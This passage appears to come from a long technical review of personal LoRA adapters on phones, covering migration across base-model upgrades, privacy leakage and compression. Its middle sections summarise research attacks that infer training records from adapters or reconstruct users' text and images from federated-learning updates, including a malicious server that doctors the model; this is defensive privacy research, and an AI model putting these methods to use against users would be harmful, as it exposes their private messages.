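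Copying the old adapter doesn't work either. In the Phi upgrade, some matrices keep their shape, so Chen and colleagues copied the parts of the adapter that still fitted. The copied adapter did 16.8 points worse than the vendor's new one. They also tried LoRASuite, a published method for converting adapters, which they had to rebuild from its equations. The new model was right 8.9% of the time with the converted adapter, compared with 26.3% with no adapter.

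Retraining on the owner's history restores the accuracy, but only if the phone still has the film descriptions and the tags that label them. An app may have good reason to keep the descriptions, but it might have deleted the tags, which record the owner's choices, if it didn't need them for retraining.

Heirloom needs the descriptions but not the tags. It uses the old personal model as a teacher, in two stages:

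1. The phone loads the old base model and the old personal adapter, and runs them on each stored film. It saves the probability the model gives to each of the 15 tags, then unloads the model.
2. The phone loads the new base model with the vendor's new adapter. It trains that adapter until the new model gives similar probabilities for the same films.

The probabilities come from the scores, z, that a model gives to the possible next words. Heirloom takes the score for each tag and ignores all other words:

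p(tag) = exp(z for that tag) / sum of exp(z) over all 15 tags

Training then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities are from the old ones:

sum over the 15 tags of p_old × log(p_old / p_new)

This is zero when the two models agree exactly. It compares only tags, so it works even though the two models divide text into tokens differently. The probabilities also carry more information than a single answer would. If the old model gave "dark comedy" and "violence" similar probabilities for a film, the new one learns to do the same. Using only the old model's top answer lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points.

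The stages run one after the other because the phone can't always hold both models in memory. While the new 4B model was training, the phone had 2.2 GB of free memory, too little for the old model's 3.9 GB of weights. The saved probabilities for 128 films take up only about 3.8 KB.

The table shows average accuracy on film tagging, in percent, for the 19 people.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
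|---|---|---|---|
| Old personal model, before the upgrade | 54.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| Vendor's new adapter | 38.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| Vendor's new adapter, with eight tagged films in the prompt | 39.4 | 49.8 | 50.9 |
| Retraining with the owner's tags | 56.7 | 61.2 | 57.2 |
| Heirloom, with the owner's films but no tags | 56.2 | 59.5 | 56.7 |
| Heirloom, with public films | 53.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 |
| Same method, with a non-personal teacher | 43.7 | 43.9 | 43.0 |

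Heirloom comes within 1.7 points of retraining on all three upgrades. The last row shows that the improvement comes from the old personal adapter, since a teacher with only the old vendor's adapter gives much worse results on the same films. The personal teacher preserves most of the accuracy even with public films, which contain no information about the owner.

Heirloom also preserves the old model's mistakes. In the first upgrade, it failed on 14% of the questions the old model had answered correctly, compared with 21% for retraining, but retraining fixed more of the old errors. Labels also help more when the task is open-ended. When writing news headlines with the larger Qwen model, Heirloom scored 13.6 on word overlap, compared with 13.4 for the old model and 14.6 for retraining.

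Retraining without the labels takes more time and power. On the OnePlus 15, retraining with labels took about 10 minutes and 5.3% of the battery, because the phone went through the films twice rather than eight times. If the phone has no stored films, it needs a larger set of public ones, and Chen and colleagues estimate that this takes about two hours and 60% of a charge.

Deleting the tags also gives the owner only limited protection, because the old model often reproduces the tags the owner gave to stored films. This is partly why Heirloom works so well on those films. Anyone who obtained the old model, its adapter and the list of films could recover many of the deleted tags.

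### What does an adapter add to prompting?

In all of these methods, the owner's records stay on the phone because the phone does the computing. They would also stay there if the phone put them in a prompt for its own model, but they would have to be uploaded if a company trained the same adapter on a server. The adapter itself therefore adds no privacy over local prompting, and the case for using one has to rest on quality, speed and prompt space.

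The evidence suggests that an adapter produces better results than examples in the prompt for people with long histories. In the film-tagging test, putting eight tagged films in the prompt improved on the vendor's new adapter by 0.5, 3.1 and 7.6 points in the three upgrades, while retraining improved on it by 17.8, 14.5 and 13.9 points. All 19 people had tagged at least 92 films.

Geyko and colleagues tested a broader group. On film tagging, personal adapters raised accuracy by 12.7 points across all the films in the test, but by only 3 points for the average person, because a few people with long histories accounted for many of the films. People with fewer than 100 records gained between 0 and 4 points, while the eight people with more gained 17. On news categories and headlines, the adapters improved overall scores by less than one point.

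Larger models may also need personal adapters less. Chen and colleagues note that in earlier work with larger models, prompting sometimes beat personal fine-tuning.

Task adapters provide much of the benefit that people might credit to personalisation. Geyko and colleagues found that a task adapter with no personal examples beat the base model given four personal examples on six of seven tasks, by 3 to 19 points. Adding the four examples to the task adapter improved results on all seven. A task adapter plus a few personal examples in the prompt may therefore be enough for someone with a short history, with no training on the phone.

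An adapter takes up no space in the prompt. In the same comparison, prompts without examples were two to five times shorter. Shorter prompts should make replies faster, and Augenstein and colleagues rank prompting as the slowest method per request, but they give no timings. Fujisawa and colleagues found that a separate adapter also slows the model down on a data-centre chip. It saves time only if running it takes less time than processing the examples would.

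Prompting and adapters also differ in what the phone must store and how easily the owner can remove a record. Prompting requires the phone to keep the owner's labelled records in readable form, but a record the owner deletes will not appear in later prompts. With an adapter, the phone can delete all the records after training. Removing a single record's influence is harder, because it is mixed with the influence of the other records in the same matrices, A and B. The surest way is to retrain the adapter without that record.

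## What can an adapter reveal about the person behind it?

A personal adapter contains only the numbers in A and B, not readable messages or film tags. Those numbers depend on the records the phone used for training, so anyone who obtains them can try to infer what the records contained. How much they can infer depends largely on where the numbers are sent.

If the adapter never leaves the phone, an attacker first needs access to the phone. If the owner shares the finished adapter, or a backup service copies it, anyone who gets the file can test it as often as they like. The attacks on finished adapters in the research below check guesses about what was in the training data. A phone can also help train an adapter shared by many people, by sending a server updates computed from its owner's records. An attacker can sometimes recover the text itself from these updates.

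### Checking a guess against a finished adapter

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. The attacker must already have the record or a good guess at it, but the answer can still be sensitive. If an app trained an adapter on a user's messages, confirming that a message to a clinic was in the training data would confirm that the user wrote to the clinic. Someone who found an adapter with no name on it could also test it on several people's public posts to see whose writing it had learned.

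The simplest attack uses the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a piece of text, the loss is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token based on the ones before it. Training lowers the loss on the training records more than on other texts, so the attacker picks a threshold and guesses that any text with a loss below it was in the training data.

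This attack failed against LoRA in an early test. In *Last One Standing*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2023) assumed an attacker who sees only a model's answers and their probabilities. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of outside records, the attack identified 1.0% of the training records, no better than chance. It did far better against examples placed in a prompt, identifying 52% of them on one data set. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of examples, since the prompt held four and the LoRA adapter was trained on 300.

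Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, argue that such results give a misleading impression of safety, because the attacker ignored the base model. Some texts have a low loss whether or not a model has trained on them. "Thank you for your message" is easy for any language model to predict, while a sentence with an unusual surname may be hard to predict even after training. The attacker can correct for this by running the text through the base model alone and measuring the difference:

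drop in loss = loss with the base model alone − loss with the adapter attached

A much lower loss on a text with the adapter than with the base model alone suggests that the adapter was trained on that text or something very similar. An attacker can nearly always make this comparison, since the adapter is useless without its base model and usually comes with a file naming that model.

### How well the attacks work

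Ran and colleagues tried fifteen attacks on adapters for GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2 7B. They trained the adapters on news articles, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions, with 8,000 to 10,000 records in each set. For each set, they tested the attacks on 512 training records and 512 others from the same source. Using the same source matters because, according to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), the apparent success of attacks on large pretrained models has often come only from some other difference between the two groups of text.

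They scored the attacks by AUC, the area under a curve. The curve plots the share of training records an attacker correctly flags against the share of other records the attacker wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging a record changes. The AUC equals the chance that the attack gives a randomly chosen training record a higher score than a randomly chosen outside record. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

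The best attack against Llama-2 focuses on the least likely tokens in a text and compares each one's probability with those of the alternatives. With the base model for comparison, it scored 0.765 on news, 0.721 on conversations and 0.775 on medical questions. Without the base model, it scored 0.735, 0.687 and 0.689. The plain loss attack scored 0.600 on the medical questions without the base model and 0.609 with it, so the base model helps most when the attacker also has a good signal to compare.

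An attack with an AUC of 0.775 can still leave the attacker unsure about any particular record. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports the share of training records an attack identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of the records that were not used in training. On a fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion weights, an attack that compares the model's loss on each record with the base model's loss identified 35.4% of training records in a news dataset, 7.8% in a set of medical instructions and 1.8% in a healthcare set.

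Suppose an attacker has 1,000 candidate messages, 10 of which were in the training data. At the highest of those rates, the attack would find three or four of the 10, along with about 10 false alarms. At the lowest, it would probably find none.

Training on the same data many times makes a model much easier to attack. Ran and colleagues used three passes through the data for their main results, because further passes made the models worse at new examples. After ten passes, the best attack AUC was close to 1.0. This is a concern for personal adapters, which often train several times on the same tens or hundreds of records. Wen and colleagues also cite earlier findings that models with smaller training sets are easier to attack.

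None of these experiments attacked an adapter trained on one person's history. The AUC of 0.775 disproves the claim that LoRA training data are safe, but a real personal adapter could leak more or less than this result suggests.

### Training an adapter to leak less

Ran and colleagues tested four defences on Llama-2. The table gives the best attack's AUC on the news articles.

| Defence | What it does | Best AUC | Cost |
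|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.765 | |
| Weight decay | Penalises large numbers in the adapter | 0.763 to 0.766 | Negligible |
| Dropout, at a rate of 95% | Switches off random parts of the network at each training step | About 0.61 | Small |
| Leaving out two matrices | Puts no adapter on the feed-forward gate and up matrices | 0.620 | Small on news, moderate on medical questions |
| Differential privacy | Limits and blurs the influence of each record | 0.527 to 0.539 | A worse model and 31 times the training time |

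They recommend dropout and leaving out the two matrices, and consider differential privacy impractical. But their recommended defences still let an attacker do better than guessing and, unlike differential privacy, offer no guarantee against a cleverer attack.

A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing any one record barely changes the odds of any result. Take two data sets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. For every set O of possible results, the procedure must satisfy

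P(result from D is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in O) + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget and δ is a small allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, one record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1. When ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, which is a very weak guarantee. Training software usually meets the definition by capping the gradient from each record and adding random noise.

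In Ran and colleagues' tests, even ε = 10 brought the attacks close to guessing, so the measured protection was much better than the guarantee. But training took 7 to 31 times as long, depending on the data, and the models were noticeably worse. If training slowed by the same factors on a phone, the 38-minute retraining run that Chen and colleagues measured would take between four and twenty hours.

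Differential privacy also has a problem specific to personal adapters, because it protects one record at a time. Noise can hide whether a particular film was in the owner's history while A and B still reveal a taste for dark comedies. Hiding the taste as well would require training to produce nearly the same adapter for any owner, so the adapter would no longer be personal. Differential privacy suits an adapter trained on many people's data much better, since removing one person need not change it much.

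### What a phone sends in federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model from updates computed on many devices, without collecting the raw data. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*, describe the version that uses LoRA. The server sends each phone the base model once, and then the current A and B in every round. Each phone works out how A and B should change to fit its owner's data and returns only that change. With U phones, the server computes

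new adapter = old adapter + (1/U) × sum of the phones' updates

and sends the result out for the next round.

The messages stay on the phones, but each update is a calculation on those messages, and gradient inversion tries to run the calculation backwards. Consider a layer that computes h = Wx + BAx for a single token with input x. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h, the gradient for A is

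(Bᵀg)xᵀ

where ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped.

This gradient has r rows, each a multiple of x. In the first layer, x still corresponds closely to a particular word, so a server that received the gradient for one token could look the word up. With a longer text, each row is a weighted sum of the inputs for all the tokens, so the server has to separate them.

LoRA makes the unmixing harder because the server gets only r such sums from each matrix A, instead of the thousands it would get from full fine-tuning. Sami and colleagues point out that DAGER, a text-recovery attack from 2024, works on LoRA only if the batch has no more tokens than the adapter's rank. With a rank-16 adapter, the attack would be limited to batches of up to 16 tokens, about one sentence.

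### A server that tampers with the model

Sami and colleagues get round this limit by assuming a malicious server that supplies a doctored base model and doctored starting values for the adapter. Their attack, MineGrad, adds a large, distinctive numerical tag to every position in the text. It sets most layers to pass tokens through unchanged, and arranges the adapter so that one chosen token dominates each sum in the gradient. The server then divides each sum by a known constant, subtracts the tag and looks up the word. At rank 4, the server can recover four tokens from each layer, so four layers are enough to recover a 16-token text.

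Across five data sets, the texts recovered from RoBERTa-base, an older and much smaller language model, scored at least 0.98 out of 1 for overlap with the originals. The attack was less successful when texts were longer or when more of them were mixed into one update. It recovered at least 97.8% of tokens from batches of eight texts, but only 42% to 52% from batches of 64.

The doctored model is useless for its supposed job, but Sami and colleagues argue that this could go unnoticed because training often runs overnight and the server needs only one round. That is plausible for an app that downloads a separate model for training, but less so for a phone's built-in model, since every feature that relied on it would break. A company that controls both the app and the server could also copy the messages directly, so the attack matters most where outsiders can check the app but not the model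 it downloads.

### A server that only watches

*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack by an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the agreed procedure but studies what it receives. The target was Gemma-3-4B, a model of realistic size for a phone. The attack recovers text one token at a time by searching for inputs that fit the patterns in the gradients of the first 15 layers. The recovered text scored 98.8 out of 100 for word overlap with the original when the attack was run on a single 16-token text, and 92.2 when it was run on eight such texts.

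The server in these tests received gradients for all the model's trainable weights except its word embeddings, far more than a LoRA update contains. TIGER shows that a 4-billion-weight model can be attacked, but not that LoRA updates from such a model leak as much. In *FedSpy-LLM*, Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026) attacked LoRA-type updates from the position of an honest server. They report strong recovery, but acknowledge that sending fewer gradients gives an attacker less to exploit.

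Images can leak too. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) reconstructed pictures from LoRA updates to a small vision model. Their server has phones train extra numbers that record where each patch of an image belongs, which makes the updates more revealing. They call the server honest because it does this openly. On small photographs, the extra numbers raised the similarity between reconstruction and original from 15.8 to 25.9 decibels. The method also recovered recognisable faces from celebrity portraits.

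| Attack | Server | What the server sees | Easiest test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sami and colleagues | Malicious | LoRA updates from a doctored model | One text of 16 tokens: near-perfect | 64 texts: 42% to 52% of tokens |
| Kalikman and colleagues | Honest | Gradients for nearly all weights | One text of 16 tokens: 98.8 out of 100 | Eight texts with added noise: 19.4 |
| Badiya and colleagues | Honest, but picks a more revealing design | LoRA updates and position data | One image: 25.9 decibels | 16 images over several training steps: 13.1 to 13.6 decibels |

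The harder tests are closer to what a phone would do. According to *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a defence, the standard assumption in this research is that the server sees one phone's unencrypted gradient from a single small batch. If a phone sent only the total change after a run like Chen and colleagues', which used roughly 93,000 tokens, the server would see many steps combined, and Badiya and colleagues' results suggest that this makes reconstruction much less effective. A phone that sent an update after every small batch would be much more exposed.

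### Protecting the updates

Adding noise to each update is the simplest defence. In Kalikman and colleagues' tests, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 cut recovery from a single text to 71.1, which is still most of the words. They didn't test the attack against stronger noise, but the model's accuracy barely suffered until the noise exceeded 0.01. Very light noise is therefore not enough, but heavier noise might work with little loss of accuracy. For images, Badiya and colleagues found that noise of 0.1 ruined the reconstructions, while capping the gradients alone did almost nothing. Stronger noise also lowered the model's accuracy.

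LoRA has a particular difficulty with noise, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SHE-LoRA*, explain. The model uses the product of B and A, so noise in each matrix multiplies through the other:

(B + noise₁)(A + noise₂) = BA + B × noise₂ + noise₁ × A + noise₁ × noise₂

Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of many phones' updates to the server. Phones can hide their individual updates by adding random numbers that cancel out in the total. The model loses no accuracy, but the phones have to coordinate, which is difficult when they run at different speeds and connect intermittently. A sum also doesn't guarantee privacy. Badiya and colleagues report good reconstructions even under secure aggregation, and Kalikman and colleagues leave secure aggregation to future work.

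Homomorphic encryption lets a server do arithmetic on numbers it cannot read. Encrypting a whole update takes a lot of computation and data transfer, so Liu and colleagues encrypt only the most sensitive columns of A, the matrix that works directly on the user's data. Compared with their baseline, this cut communication by 95% and encryption work by 99.8%, and the attacks they tried recovered nothing from batches of eight or more. However, all the phones share one key, and the scheme assumes that none of them passes it to the server, which a single dishonest participant among millions could do.

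Augenstein and colleagues at Google suggest instead training their shared hypernetwork with a newer form of federated learning, which runs in a trusted execution environment on a server. This is a sealed-off part of a computer, designed so that even its operator cannot read the data inside. Training there avoids the limits of the phone's hardware and hides individual gradients from the operator. However, users' data leave their phones, and their privacy depends on the server's hardware and software.

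### Deleting one person's part

Removing one person's influence from a shared model is very hard once the model has been trained on data from thousands of people. *Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) describes a design from Microsoft AI that avoids this problem by never training shared weights on personal data. The design has a fixed base model, four shared adapters for different subjects, and a 2 to 5 MB folder for each user. The folder holds a rank-4 personal adapter and some smaller settings, and deleting it removes the user's influence from the system.

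To check this, the researchers ran the model without the folder and compared its word frequencies with those of a model that had never been personalised. The comparison passed 82% to 89% of the time. They attribute the failures to random variation in the model's output, which is reasonable because the software runs the same weights in both cases. They tested only four invented users, and they describe the personalisation as moderate because the personal adapter is small.

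Deleting the folder does not remove copies in a backup, and it does not protect the data before the deletion. Keeping adapters separate does not hide their contents either. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) combined separate adapters for different subjects and could still distinguish material the adapters covered from material they did not, with an AUC of about 0.65.

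### Someone who holds the phone

Keeping an adapter on the phone protects it from a curious server operator, but not from a thief, a relative or a repair shop with access to the phone's contents. If the owner's messages are still there, anyone with that access can read them directly, and the adapter reveals little more. The adapter matters more when the owner has deleted the messages but the adapter remains.

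Someone who can only use the phone's features can question the personalised model and read its answers, much like the attacker in Wen and colleagues' tests. Someone who can copy the files is in a stronger position, because the phone holds both the adapter and its base model. Like the attacker in Ran and colleagues' tests, they would have full access to both models and unlimited time to compare them. They could test whether the owner had written a particular message, with the uncertain success rates described above, or rerun a film-tagging adapter to recover deleted tags.

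An owner who wants to erase a private history has to delete both the records and the adapter, including any backup copies.

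## How small can an adapter be made?

A developer can shrink an adapter by storing fewer numbers or by using fewer bits for each. The smallest useful adapters of 2026 take up less than 30 bytes, but they work only because the receiving device already holds, or can calculate, nearly everything else it needs.

### Lowering the rank

Halving the rank halves the file, and the device still needs only the base model to run the adapter. How much performance is lost depends on the task. Fujisawa and colleagues' adapters lost far more on school maths than on summarising. In *PreFT*, Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on a general collection of instructions and found almost no loss from using a low rank. The model averaged 13.9 on a set of standard tests without an adapter, 49.6 with a rank-1 adapter and 49.7 with a rank-64 adapter. The base model probably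 had most of the necessary knowledge already and mainly had to learn to follow instructions.

Even at rank 1, the lowest that ordinary LoRA allows, an adapter file is fairly large. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, put the minimum for Llama 3 8B at about 3 million parameters, or 6 MB at 16 bits.

### Using fewer bits per number

Gordon, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Compressing Sine-Activated Low-Rank Adapters through Post-Training Quantization*, measured the effects of rank and quantisation together. They trained adapters for Llama 3 8B on 15,000 commonsense reasoning examples, then compressed them without further training. For a 2-bit adapter, the software picks the four values that best fit the numbers in each matrix and replaces every number with the nearest of the four. The file then stores two bits for each number, plus the four values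 for each matrix.

The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on eight sets of commonsense questions. "Sine" is a modified adapter that uses the same number of stored weights.

| Bits per number | | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | LoRA | 69.7 | 71.0 | 74.7 | 75.2 | 77.3 |
| | Sine | 70.0 | 73.7 | 75.1 | 76.4 | 77.9 |
| | Size (MB) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
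| 3 | LoRA | 70.0 | 73.1 | 75.5 | 76.5 | 78.4 |
| | Sine | 70.5 | 74.4 | 75.9 | 77.7 | 78.6 |
| | Size (MB) | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 11.9 |
| 5 | LoRA | 69.4 | 73.1 | 75.6 | 76.7 | 78.6 |
| | Sine | 69.8 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 78.1 | 78.8 |
| | Size (MB) | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 18.1 |
| 16 | LoRA | 73.7 | 74.8 | 76.5 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| | Sine | 72.8 | 75.1 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 78.9 |
| | Size (MB) | 3.4 | 6.8 | 13.5 | 27.1 | 54.0 |

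At rank 16, cutting plain LoRA from 16 bits to 2 shrinks the file from 54.0 to 8.6 MB and lowers accuracy from 79.0% to 77.3%. Keeping 16 bits and lowering the rank instead reduces accuracy more. A rank-4 adapter takes up 13.5 MB and gets 76.5%, and a rank-2 adapter takes up 6.8 MB and gets 74.8%. For a given file size, it was usually better in these tests to keep the rank high and use fewer bits.

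The phone needs software to unpack the file, but no extra data. In Gordon and colleagues' scheme, the software turns the 2-bit codes back into ordinary numbers before the adapter runs. The scheme therefore reduces download size and storage, but not working memory.

### What the sine function adds

A plain adapter adds BAx to a layer's output. The sine version adds

(1/γ) × sin(ωBA) x

The phone multiplies B by A, multiplies every entry of the result by a fixed number ω, takes the sine of each entry, and divides it by another fixed number, γ. The file still contains only A and B.

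Taking the sine of each entry lets the correction have a higher rank than the product it is computed from. For example, a matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1, because the second row is twice the first. The sines of those entries, in radians, are roughly (0.84, 0.91) and (0.91, −0.76). Neither of these rows is a multiple of the other, so the rank is now 2. In a matrix with thousands of rows, the same step can turn a rank-8 product into a correction of much higher rank.

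Gordon and colleagues measure this with the stable rank, which shows how evenly a matrix spreads its effect over different directions:

stable rank = (sum of the squares of all singular values) / (square of the largest singular value)

A matrix's stable rank depends on its singular values, which are the strengths of its separate directions. Gordon and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, quantisation can't change the stable rank much. A low-rank adapter therefore remains about as limited after compression, but applying a sine function afterwards can relax those limits.

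In the table, the sine version beats plain LoRA at every rank when both are quantised. At rank 8 and 5 bits, it scores 78.1% with 9.1 MB, slightly better than plain LoRA at 16 bits with 27.1 MB. When both use 16 bits, it does slightly worse than plain LoRA at ranks 1 and 16. It also did worse at 1 and 2 bits when Gordon and colleagues adapted CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify pictures. They suggest that the sine is less able to raise the stable rank when quantisation is this coarse.

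The sine function also adds computation that the file sizes don't reflect. A phone can run a plain adapter efficiently by calculating Ax first and then multiplying by B. With the sine version, it has to calculate every entry of BA before taking the sines, so it must build a correction as large as W for each adapted matrix, either once in advance or each time it uses the matrix.

### One bit or less

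Quantising a finished adapter to one bit is crude, but a developer can train an adapter with that restriction in place. *BQ-LoRA* (Park and Lee, 2026) restricts every number in the stored A and B to +1 or −1, and adds one number per adapted matrix to set the overall strength of its correction. During training, the software keeps full-precision versions of A and B, uses only their signs to make predictions, and adjusts the full-precision versions as if the rounding had not happened. The method therefore saves no memory during training, so it wouldn't make personal adapters easier to train on a phone.

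For Qwen2.5-7B, switching from a 16-bit to a one-bit adapter shrank the file from 19.7 MB to 1.3 MB and raised the average score on six benchmarks from 63.7 to about 66.5. Much of that gain came from a test of following instructions, on which the model scored 54.3 before fine-tuning, 43.3 with the 16-bit adapter and up to 52.7 with a one-bit adapter. Park and Lee had trained both adapters on general instruction data, which this model hardly needed. The one-bit adapter fitted that data less closely, so it lowered the score less. On Llama 2 7B, the one-bit adapters averaged about a point less than the 16-bit one, mainly because they scored roughly nine points lower on a test of truthfulness.

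David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, ask how far an adapter can shrink before it loses its effect. For a file of size r, they calculate

gain retained = (L₀ − Lᵣ) / (L₀ − L)

where L₀ is the loss of the base model alone on new examples, L is the loss with the full adapter and Lᵣ is the loss with the compressed one. They then look for the smallest file that retains 90% of the gain. To get below one bit per number, they drop some of the adapter's directions entirely and store the rest at one bit.

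For maths training, the minimum size was 0.41 bits per number on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on the closely related Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At those rates, the 35 MB adapter for Qwen3-1.7B would shrink to between 0.9 and 2.2 MB, though that model's rate could well be different. Training on more varied material raised the minimum size.

Copying the numbers more accurately doesn't guarantee a better result. David and colleagues compared simple rounding with a method designed to minimise the error in the weights, both at about one bit per number. The second method had slightly less error but kept only 3% of the gain, while simple rounding kept 86%. The second method saved space by removing rows that contained small numbers but strongly affected the model's behaviour.

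Compression can reverse an adapter's effect. David and colleagues trained an adapter on maths questions paired with worked solutions to other questions. The adapter cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 77.6% to 23.7%. After heavy compression, the same adapter raised accuracy to 82.9%. The adapter's strongest directions caused most of the damage, and compression had weakened them. Developers who have tested an adapter therefore need to test it again after compressing it.

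### Building the adapter from parts the phone has

A file can be much smaller still if the phone supplies most of the adapter's matrices. VeRA, a method from 2023, uses random matrices for A and B, shares them between layers and never trains them. The file contains only the numbers that scale the matrices' rows. The phone can regenerate the matrices if it has the same random number generator and starting value.

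LoRA-XS takes its matrices from the base model instead. Software breaks each W down into directions ordered by strength and keeps the strongest r of them. The layer then computes with

W + UΣRVᵀ

where U and V hold those directions, Σ holds their strengths and R is a small square matrix. Only R needs training, so the file contains r² numbers per matrix, however wide the model is.

TinyLoRA, the method that Morris and colleagues introduced in February 2026, shrinks R as well. It builds R as a weighted sum of fixed random matrices:

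R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ

The adapter file contains only the weights v₁ to vᵤ, which all the layers can share. With 13 of these weights, which take up 26 bytes, Qwen2.5-7B solved 91% of GSM8K problems, up from 76%. With 120 weights, it solved 95%.

Training 13 numbers usually gains less than those 15 points. Morris and colleagues also trained on harder problems and compared the results with published scores, in which the unadapted model already got 88.2% on GSM8K. In that comparison, training 13 numbers raised the model's average on six maths benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1, and training 196 raised it to 53.2. Full fine-tuning, which changed 7.6 billion numbers, reached 55.2.

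These results depend on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training rewards the correct attempts. When Morris and colleagues trained the model to imitate written solutions instead, it reached only 83% on GSM8K with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. They suggest that imitation forces an adapter to absorb every detail of the examples, relevant or not, while rewards only indicate which attempts were correct. They also suspect the model already knew the maths and mostly learned a more suitable style, such as writing longer answers. If so, a few bytes can bring out an ability the base model already has, but could not teach it a new subject or a person's taste in films.

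Llama models responded less, barely improving with fewer than five numbers and needing about 500 to reach 85%. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) reran TinyLoRA on ten models and confirmed that it keeps most of the gain from full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5. Their experiments also covered only maths. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies the method to a model that controls a robot, adapting its style with a handful to a few hundred numbers.

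With so few numbers to set, training doesn't need a backward pass. Kulkarni and colleagues tried different values, counted how many problems the model solved with each, and used a statistical model to choose which values to try next. For adapters of up to four numbers, this matched or beat reinforcement learning overall, using about 30% of the computation and no more memory than running the model. The method could suit phone chips whose software supports only the forward pass, but it requires a task whose answers software can check.

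To use a 26-byte adapter, a phone also needs the random matrices and the base model's strongest directions. It could calculate the directions from W or download them once. Morris and colleagues use the strongest two directions of each matrix, so U and V together are about as big as a rank-2 adapter. For Qwen3-1.7B they would take up 4.4 MB, and any number of later adapters could reuse them.

### Eight numbers per user

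Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, apply the same idea to personal adapters. Their system, LINEUP, replaces each person's adapter with eight numbers and a large set of shared parts. The shared parts include 32 small adapters trained on many other people's data. For each request, the system selects four of them using the owner's history, and weights them according to the history and the request itself. It then shifts the model's internal values in one to three of the middle layers:

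h′ = h + Vc

Here V is a shared matrix and c is the owner's eight-number code. The system first estimates c from the history, then improves the estimate with ten training steps on examples from the same history.

Sui and colleagues found that LINEUP beat private LoRA adapters on all 12 measures of quality across six tasks with Llama-2-7B. The table shows two of these tasks, with accuracy for film tags and word overlap for paper titles, both scored out of 100.

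| Method | Numbers trained per user | Film tags | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter shared by everyone | 0 | 47.0 | 47.7 |
| Private LoRA | 4.19 million | 61.9 | 53.5 |
| LINEUP without the user's code | 0 | 63.4 | 54.9 |
| LINEUP | 8 | 64.5 | 56.4 |

The eight-number code accounts for little of the improvement. On film tags, choosing and weighting the shared adapters adds 16.4 points over a single adapter for everyone, and the code adds another 1.1. When Sui and colleagues chose the candidate adapters at random instead of from the person's history, accuracy fell to 49.7%. Much of the personalisation therefore comes from the history, and the system must keep either the history or a summary of it as well as the code.

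LINEUP also suits a server better than a phone. Each user's code takes up 16 bytes, compared with 8.39 MB for a private adapter, but the shared parts take up about 151 MB. Sui and colleagues calculate that LINEUP saves space only with 17 or more users. On a phone with one owner, it would need about 151 MB, while a shared task adapter plus a private one would need about 21 MB. They also trained separate shared parts for each task, so a phone that personalised several features would need several sets.

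### What the receiving device must hold

All these methods need the base model. The table lists what else the device needs. The sizes come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What the file contains | What else the device needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower rank | Thinner A and B | Nothing | 6.8 MB (rank 2) |
| Quantisation | A and B in a few bits per number | Software to unpack them | 8.6 MB (rank 16, 2 bits) |
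| Quantisation with sine | The same | Also the values of ω and γ, and room to build full-size corrections | 9.1 MB (rank 8, 5 bits) |
| One-bit training | Signs and a strength for each matrix | Software to unpack them | 1.3 MB |
| TinyLoRA | A few weights | The base model's strongest directions and fixed random matrices | 26 bytes |
| LINEUP | A code for one user | 151 MB of shared parts and the user's history or a summary | 16 bytes |

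### Reaching a million phones

An adapter is already tiny beside its base model. Llama 3 8B, for example, has about 8 billion weights at two bytes each, or about 16 GB. Gordon and colleagues explain why a developer might still compress the adapter. If phones already hold a common model, the developer may want to send an adapter to thousands or millions of them, and the total traffic is the file size multiplied by the number of phones.

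| File | Size | Traffic for a million phones |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, 16 bits | 16 GB | 16,000 TB |
| Rank-16 adapter, 16 bits | 54 MB | 54 TB |
| Rank-16 adapter, 2 bits | 8.6 MB | 8.6 TB |

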